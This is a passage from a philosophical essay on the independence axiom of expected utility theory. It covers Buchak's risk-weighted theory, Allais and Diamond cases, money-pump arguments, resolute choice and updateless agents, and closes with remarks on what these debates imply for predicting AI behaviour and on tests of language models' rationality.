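In these scores, separability fails at ticket 1, whose effect depends on what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Reducing ticket 1's prize from $1 million to nothing lowers the score by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 when tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, but by only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021 when they pay nothing. The drop is more than nine times as large when ticket 1 is the only ticket that pays nothing. Raising the prize on tickets 2 to 11 from $1 million to $5 million adds 0.01 in both choices. Buchak's agent still satisfies the sure-thing principle as long as changing the prize that both options share leaves the states in the same order from worst to best. In Allais's problem, the change moves tickets 12 to 100 from the middle of the order to the bottom.

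Like Savage's theorem, Buchak's derives numbers from preferences. As a review of *Risk and Rationality* explains, anyone who satisfies her axioms has a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and utilities that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. So preferences can violate the sure-thing principle and still have a definite structure. Whether that structure is rational depends on whether one may care about the worst states in this way.

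### Regret and disappointment

Defenders of expected utility, including John Broome and Carlsmith, often reply that the table leaves out feelings such as regret. If drawing ticket 1 and winning nothing is a worse outcome when you turned down a sure million than when you didn't, the two choices don't have the same structure, and Allais's answers don't violate the sure-thing principle.

The bad feeling would have to be very bad, however. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble beats the sure million by 0.09. The feeling arises on only one ticket in a hundred, so it must lower utility by more than 9, which is nine times the utility of the million. If $5 million has a utility of 1.3 instead, the feeling need only lower utility by more than 2.

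It also matters whether the feeling is regret or disappointment. Regret compares what you got with what another choice would have given you on the same ticket. In both problems, the safer option pays a million on ticket 1, so anyone who sees the ticket has as much to regret after the long shot as after the gamble. The regret therefore lowers both scores equally and can't explain why people switch. Disappointment compares what you got with what your own gamble might have paid on other tickets. This comparison does differ between the two options, since the gamble pays at least a million on 99 tickets and the long shot pays something on only ten.

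People explain their Allais choices in different ways. Buchak cites a small 2003 study by Adam Oliver, who used health outcomes instead of money. Of 38 people, 14 showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two seemed to judge gains and losses from a shifting reference point, and three did both. James Joyce argues that shifting reference points, together with an exaggerated dislike of losses, can produce the whole pattern. Both he and Buchak consider that combination irrational.

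If we may redescribe outcomes however we like, the sure-thing principle rules out no preferences. Richard Pettigrew argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. For example, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.09 and a risk-weighted score of 0.9901. If we subtract the difference, 0.0999, from each outcome, on the grounds that each is now "an outcome of a gamble this risky", the expected utility also becomes 0.9901. The same method works for any gamble and any risk function. Broome tries to prevent this by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That seems right, but we then have to decide whether it is rational to prefer a million dollars from a safe source to a million dollars from a risky one, which is very close to what Buchak and her critics disagree about.

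To test whether Allais preferences depend on feelings about the outcome, suppose an anonymous donor chooses among the four options on behalf of a charity, then forgets the choice. She never learns which ticket came up, and the charity never learns that there was a draw. If she still makes Allais's choices, neither regret nor disappointment can explain them. It wouldn't be bizarre for her to want the charity to have its million for sure. But if each million saves 200 lives, the gamble saves 278 on average, and the case for safety looks weaker when nobody would be upset if ticket 1 came up. If utility is proportional to lives saved, the utilities are 0, 1 and 5, and even Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² now favors the gamble, which scores 0.99² + 0.10² × 4 = 1.0201, against 1 for the sure million. Restoring Allais's pattern requires a more cautious function, such as p³.

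God's wheel removes the feelings more thoroughly, and because the wheel is not part of any world, we also cannot redescribe an outcome as a "world from a risky source". Someone who still has Allais preferences in this case must care about how outcomes are spread across worlds, beyond what happens in any of them.

### When every prize is a whole life

Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have argued that Buchak's theory has trouble with the preferences that motivated it. A million dollars is not a final outcome, since you might win it and fall ill, or lose it in a lawsuit. In expected utility theory, we can replace an uncertain prize with its average utility without changing the gamble's value, but in Buchak's theory, lumping outcomes together hides some of the risk. For example, with r(p) = p², an equal chance of 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9. If we first combine the two lower outcomes into a prize worth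 their own risk-weighted score of 1/4, the gamble scores only 4/9. Buchak agrees that her theory applies only to outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about.

Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centered on 0, 1 or 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the sure million now scores 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, while the long shot for $5 million still beats the long shot for $1 million. Allais's pattern disappears because the "sure" million is now risky too and loses its special appeal. They tried other risk functions of the form pˣ and found none that restores the pattern at this standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 restore it, but you must then believe there is less than a 10⁻²³ chance that your life with the million turns out no better than you would have expected without it.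 These risk functions are also extreme. Even with p², someone who valued every dollar equally would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $299.

Buchak has two replies. One is that the curves should be lopsided, because a million dollars usually makes life great, with a long tail of worse possibilities, while life without it is usually fine, with a long tail of better ones. She also lowers the utility of $5 million to 1.3. The Allais pattern then returns with r(p) = p² and a spread she reports as 0.17. Thoma and Weisberg answered that 0.17 is a scale parameter and that the curve's standard deviation is about 0.106. Her model still gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that life with the million is no better than life without it is expected to be. Weisberg estimated his own chance of dying prematurely in the coming year at about 4,000 times that.

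Her other reply is that people treat the Allais problem as a thought experiment, in which a million dollars stands in for something valuable in itself. Her theory captures their reasoning about that simple case. If they reason the same way about real money, with all its uncertainties, they may be making a mistake. Thoma and Weisberg consider this a large retreat, since Buchak set out to defend ordinary decision-makers, who never face a choice without background risk. They also ask why we should trust an intuition about the simple case if we misapply it almost everywhere else.

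Their answer seems strong as a point about practical advice. It is weaker against Buchak in heaven, where each prize is a complete world, a sure world really is sure, and her theory applies without any of these difficulties. But much of the appeal of the sure million came from imagining what it would do for an uncertain life, so we can't assume that our intuitions about money carry over to whole worlds.

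### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem when he objected to Harsanyi's use of expected utility for society as a whole. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a medicine that you can't divide. You are indifferent between Ann getting it and Bob getting it, but you would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
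| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Toss a coin | Ann | Bob |

The two options have the same outcome on heads, and you are indifferent between their outcomes on tails, so separability implies that the toss is no better than giving the medicine to Ann. Buchak's theory also implies this. If both outcomes have the same utility, the risk function has no difference in utility to weight, and the two options get the same score. So Diamond's preference departs further from orthodoxy than Allais's does, because it favors an option that is no better in any state.

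Redescription is more convincing here. "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" differs from "Ann gets it because you picked her" in how you treated Bob, and that is a fact about the world. Once outcomes include it, the toss gives a better outcome in both states, so preferring the toss is consistent with separability. But suppose God again spins the wheel, to choose between a world where an official hands the medicine to Ann and one where the official hands it to Bob, with no toss in either. Bob's treatment in the first world is the same whether or not God spun the wheel. Redescription can't account for someone who still prefers the spin, because they value a chance that is not part of either world, and it is hard to see whom that chance benefits.

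### Value that depends on what might have been

Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson address both cases more directly by letting the value of what actually happens depend on what would have happened otherwise. On their view, ending up with nothing is worse if you would almost certainly have won, and Ann's getting the medicine is better if Bob would have got it on tails. They extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to allow desires about such counterfactual facts, and show that Allais's and Diamond's preferences can then maximize expected desirability.

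This gives up separability between ordinary outcomes, since how good it is to get nothing on ticket 1 depends on what the other tickets would have paid. But value is still separable across possibilities specified by both what happens and what would have happened. The value of each one doesn't depend on the others, so we can average as before.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives axioms for a related idea. Each outcome lists the decision, its result and the results the alternatives would have had. A doctor could then count a death that a new drug causes as worse than one it would have prevented. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also applies to lotteries over these longer descriptions, but an agent who satisfies its axioms there may still violate independence in her preferences over lotteries on actual results. Koch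 and colleagues recover ordinary utilities by adding an axiom that makes counterfactual results irrelevant. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries if they involve the same decision in the same circumstances and give the same chances of each actual result. So an agent with Allais preferences can satisfy independence over the longer descriptions, provided she rejects this further axiom.

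They illustrate this with a version of the paradox in which most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They add a term for regret to each payoff, governed by a parameter λ, and recover both preferences when λ is 0.003 or more. But at 0.003, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 is about as bad as losing $163,000. A λ of 0.0025 also works, and reduces the equivalent loss to about $22,000. The calculation also assumes that the two options have separate draws. With a single draw for both, as in the table of 100 tickets, this kind of regret can't produce Allais's choices, for the reason given earlier.

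The two proposals also differ over which counterfactuals matter. Bradley and Stefánsson's agent can care about how the coin might have landed, as Diamond's case requires. Koch and colleagues track what other decisions would have brought about, so they could accommodate Diamond's preference only by attaching extra value to the decision to toss. The corresponding question in Carlsmith's set-up is whether a world can be better or worse because of which other worlds God's wheel might have selected. If it can, a complete description of the world doesn't determine its value, and independence holds only for prizes whose descriptions also include how else the wheel might have stopped.

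## Can an ideally rational agent have non-separable values?

Allais preferences cause trouble when you learn part of the result before you choose, though they look harmless when you make each choice once and for all. The agent from the last section assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and her risk function is r(p) = p². She again faces the sure million and the gamble, but now the organizer draws the ticket first and announces whether its number is between 12 and 100. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it isn't, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1.

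Before the announcement, the scores are the same as in the one-off choice, 1 for the million and 0.9901 for the gamble, so she plans to take the million. Suppose she then hears that the ticket is between 1 and 11. The gamble now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. The million still scores 1, so she now wants to gamble.

If she foresees this, she will pay beforehand to have the gamble removed. By her own reckoning, it is worth paying any fee that lowers her utility by less than 0.0099 to avoid ending up with the gamble. But the fee leaves her with slightly less than $1 million whichever ticket comes up. She could have had the full million on every ticket by keeping her money and then turning down the gamble.

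She has no such trouble with the second Allais choice. Ruling out tickets that pay nothing multiplies the scores of both gambles by the same factor, so she plans to choose the gamble on $5 million and still wants to after the announcement. Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes an agent, Frieda, with the opposite problem. Frieda prefers a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so she keeps to her plan in the first choice and abandons it in the second. Anyone who treats the two choices alike once tickets 12 to 100 are ruled out will depart from Allais's answers in one of them.

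### Hammond's argument

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of case into a general argument for independence. It has two premises, which we can call "look only ahead" and "keep to your plans". The first requires you to judge each choice only by what can still happen. The second requires you to choose, at each stage, as you would have if you had settled on a complete plan at the start.

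Suppose you prefer A to B. God's wheel will produce C with probability 1 − p, and otherwise you will choose between A and B. If you consider only what can still happen, you will choose A, whatever C was. If you also keep to your plans, you must have preferred the plan of choosing A (the lottery ApC) to the plan of choosing B (BpC). This holds for every C, so your preferences satisfy independence. With some technical assumptions, the two premises imply all of expected utility theory. Carlsmith's point about telling God your answer before or after the flip is an informal version of the same argument.

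An agent who violates independence has to give up one of the premises. A sophisticated chooser gives up "keep to your plans". She predicts what she will want later and picks the best option now given those predictions. Our agent does this when she pays the fee. A resolute chooser, as the philosopher Edward McClennen described her in 1990, gives up "look only ahead". She adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, so she pays nothing and takes the million.

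### Who can be pumped

An agent who ignores her later choices does worse than either. Suppose she begins with a commitment to gamble if the ticket is between 1 and 11. She pays to swap it for a commitment to take the million, and after the announcement she pays again to swap back. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, she has paid once for a swap that made no difference. A sophisticated chooser avoids this loss because she foresees the second swap.

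*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, originally concluded that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that this is wrong on the usual definition, which says you are money-pumped if you knowingly end up paying for something you could have kept for free. Paying the fee in our example fits that definition, and the essay now includes a note accepting the correction.

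Gustafsson (2022) gives the general form of the money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose you prefer A to B but prefer BpC (B with probability p, otherwise C) to ApC, and you currently hold BpC. You can pay a small fee to keep it for good. If you don't pay and C doesn't come up, you will be offered A in exchange for B. You know you would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing ApC. Since you prefer BpC, you pay. In our example, B and C are both $1 million, A is the gamble on the remaining 11 tickets, and p is 0.11.

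This recipe relies on what you would choose once only 11 tickets are left, which can't be inferred from your two Allais choices. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, avoids this problem by letting a coin decide which Allais choice you face. Suppose you would pay a dollar to get your preferred option in each. On heads, you pay for the sure million instead of the gamble. On tails, you pay for a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. Before the toss, this gives you a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If you had taken the other option both times, you would have had the same chances and kept your dollar.

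The argument assumes only that a lottery gets worse if every prize in it gets worse and the probabilities stay the same, and Buchak accepts a stronger principle than that. It does not assume that you should be neutral about risk. Gustafsson's later book adds a preliminary offer. You start with the options you don't prefer, and can pay 50 cents now to rule out the swaps that would later cost you a dollar. If you look ahead, you pay and end up 50 cents worse off however the coin and the tickets turn out.

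### Sticking to the plan

None of this harms a resolute chooser, who takes the options that make the best overall plan and refuses the swaps. The economist Mark Machina offered a reason she might want to choose this way. He argued that someone with non-separable preferences regards a risk she has already borne as something she has consumed, which is still relevant after it is over. A past risk would then be like the wine that Schwarz's drinker had on Monday. The comparison is imperfect, because the drinker did have the wine, whereas the other tickets were never drawn.

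Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what sticking to a plan could involve, and thinks none of them helps. If the agent still prefers the gamble after the announcement but takes the million anyway, she acts against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about. She might reply that the plan serves her ends, since planning to take the million was better than planning to gamble. But that was a reason to adopt the plan, and she now prefers what she would get by deviating from it.

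Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants to gamble. In that case she escapes the pump by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate. Ordinary plans don't seem to do that, and if this one did, it would give her a free way to bind herself, which the original problem doesn't include. We could add that option and charge for it.

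She might instead care about sticking to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that if this is a second-order desire, it should already count toward her overall preferences, which would make "the million, as planned" a different outcome from "the million". He also compares caring about a past decision after her reasons for it have lapsed to honoring a sunk cost. This response is not available in Carlsmith's heaven anyway, since no prize there can include having kept to a plan. Gustafsson's last account, on which you follow your plan unless you prefer not to, does not help her because she does prefer not to.

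In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, its author gives the better reply that a resolute agent's preferences were about the whole course of events from the start. On this view, 1.65 was never the right score for the gamble, because even after the announcement our agent should score all 100 tickets, including the 89 that can no longer win. That scoring still favors the million, so she can choose it without changing her preferences or acting against them.

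But consider two such agents who have both just heard that the ticket is between 1 and 11. Each can have $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Tickets 12 to 100 would have paid the first agent $1 million and the second nothing. The first takes the million and the second gambles, even though the same outcomes are still possible for both. Such agents also need to decide which past risks should affect their choices. If the tickets ruled out a minute ago still count, it is hard to see why the risks they ran last year, or at birth, should not count too.

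Gustafsson excludes such agents by assuming that whether a choice is rational never depends on parts of the decision tree you can no longer reach. This assumption is very plausible, but it is close to separability applied to choices over time. Someone who already thinks that the value of one possibility depends on the others has a reason to reject it. To avoid paying in the money pumps, she must accept that things that can no longer happen still bear on what she should do.

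### Are gambles among an agent's ends?

Thoma thinks both sides have overlooked whether our agent's attitudes to gambles are among her ends, or whether she cares only about outcomes and values gambles as a means to them. Instrumental rationality means serving your ends well, whatever they are, so we need to know which is true of her before we criticize her.

Suppose an agent's attitudes to gambles are among her ends. If the gambles that count are those open to her at the time, she makes no mistake. She pays the fee because it secures the prospect she then likes best, and if she hadn't paid, she would have gambled later for the same reason. If the gambles that count are those open at the start, she should stick to her plan, and the rule "look only ahead" is wrong. Each of Hammond's premises makes sense on one of these views, but neither view supports both. Allowing ends of this kind also permits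 too much. Someone who loved certainty enough could choose a sure $1 over a coin flip between $2 and $3, even though the flip pays more however the coin lands.

Now suppose she cares only about outcomes. Paying the fee is then clearly a mistake, because it leaves her with less on every ticket. But it is no longer clear that she must follow her preference for the gamble after the announcement. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, deciding whether to give up 40 of them for a coin flip that might win him 100. His desire for cookies doesn't settle which he should choose, so either choice seems rational. Likewise, our agent can take the million without failing to serve her ends, even though she leans toward the gamble. She could also refuse to pay the fee and then gamble. Either way, she avoids a sure loss without needing separable preferences.

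The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has objected that the free million was never available to the agent, because she would predictably have gambled. Thoma answers that it is out of reach only because she insists on following her later preference, which an agent who cares only about outcomes need not do. Gustafsson responds to this kind of objection by agreeing that the agent's choice to pay may be rational given her preferences, but he says the problem is her preferences, which put the better option out of reach.

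Gustafsson and Thoma therefore disagree mainly about whether it is irrational to choose against your own preference between gambles. Gustafsson thinks it always is, because such preferences account for everything you care about. Thoma thinks that if you care only about outcomes, the preference is one of several permissible ways to pursue them, and you may set it aside. On her view, money-pump arguments don't establish independence. But her view also makes theories like Buchak's less useful as guides to action. If our agent may ignore her ranking of gambles when following it would leave her worse off, the ranking doesn't tell her what to do after the announcement.

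### Updateless agents

Researchers working on decision theory for AI reached a similar position in a different way. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before its observations, and follows that policy whatever it observes. If it had our agent's risk function, it would take the million. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, writes in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that the theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. He had noticed that uncertainty about who or where you are in the world does not seem to satisfy the axiom.

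A 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in this tradition, is central to the essay. Garrabrant says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that when you make an observation, you stop caring about the worlds where it went differently. He concludes that expected utility maximization is a mistake. The assumption he objects to is "look only ahead", which is a premise of Hammond's argument. His objection applies less well to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns a single choice between lotteries, with no observations.

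One reader of the essay replied that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence when it chooses between policies. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a coin and asks you for $1 however it lands. It also fines you $1,000 if it predicts that you would have refused had the coin landed the other way. Once you have seen the coin, paying gains you nothing, because your fine depends on what you would have done in the other case. But always paying costs $1 and always refusing costs $1,000, so an updateless agent pays, and it can reach this decision by ranking policies by expected utility. Updatelessness therefore lets an agent violate independence without losing money, but doesn't give it a reason to do so.

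Garrabrant gives a separate argument from fairness. In his example, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and her husband Bob wants, more strongly, to live in Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far more than Boston. They agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob gains so much if he gets it. When it does fall through, they keep to the agreement and wouldn't pay a penny to switch to Boston. Their preferences violate independence even over whole policies, yet nobody can money-pump them. Bob may still wonder why he should give way to Alice in the world where he didn't get the job, in return for a benefit he gets only in worlds that didn't happen.

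The essay's other example is ergodicity economics, a program associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. Several readers doubted that this violates independence. When each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth, maximizing the growth rate leads to the same choices as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies the axiom. The author replied that the two rules lead to different choices when bets add to wealth instead. But an agent can also stick to a plan while satisfying independence, so to support the essay's case, the example would need a point at which an agent who looked only ahead would abandon the plan.

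### What this implies for AI systems

Some AI researchers, including Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky, have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. They argue that others can exploit an agent that violates the axioms, and that a highly capable system would not leave itself open to this, so it will act as if it maximizes expected utility. Critics can accept that there is a money pump for independence, but they point out that there is none for continuity. They add that avoiding exploitation takes computation that a system could use for something else, and that it matters only if someone knows the system's preferences and can take advantage of them. So a very capable system might still violate independence in situations it rarely meets. Even if a system does maximize expected utility, we can predict little about its behavior until we know something about its utilities, because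 any behavior fits some utility function.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models against the four axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. One test of independence checks whether a model that prefers $30 to $20 also prefers a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both gambles otherwise pay $10. But the prompts for this axiom told the models to maximize their monetary gain, so the results are weak evidence about the models' own attitudes to risk. A separate experiment is more informative because it omitted that instruction. In it, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, weighted probabilities almost linearly, as independence requires. When the researchers prompted it to act afraid, it gave even high probabilities little weight.
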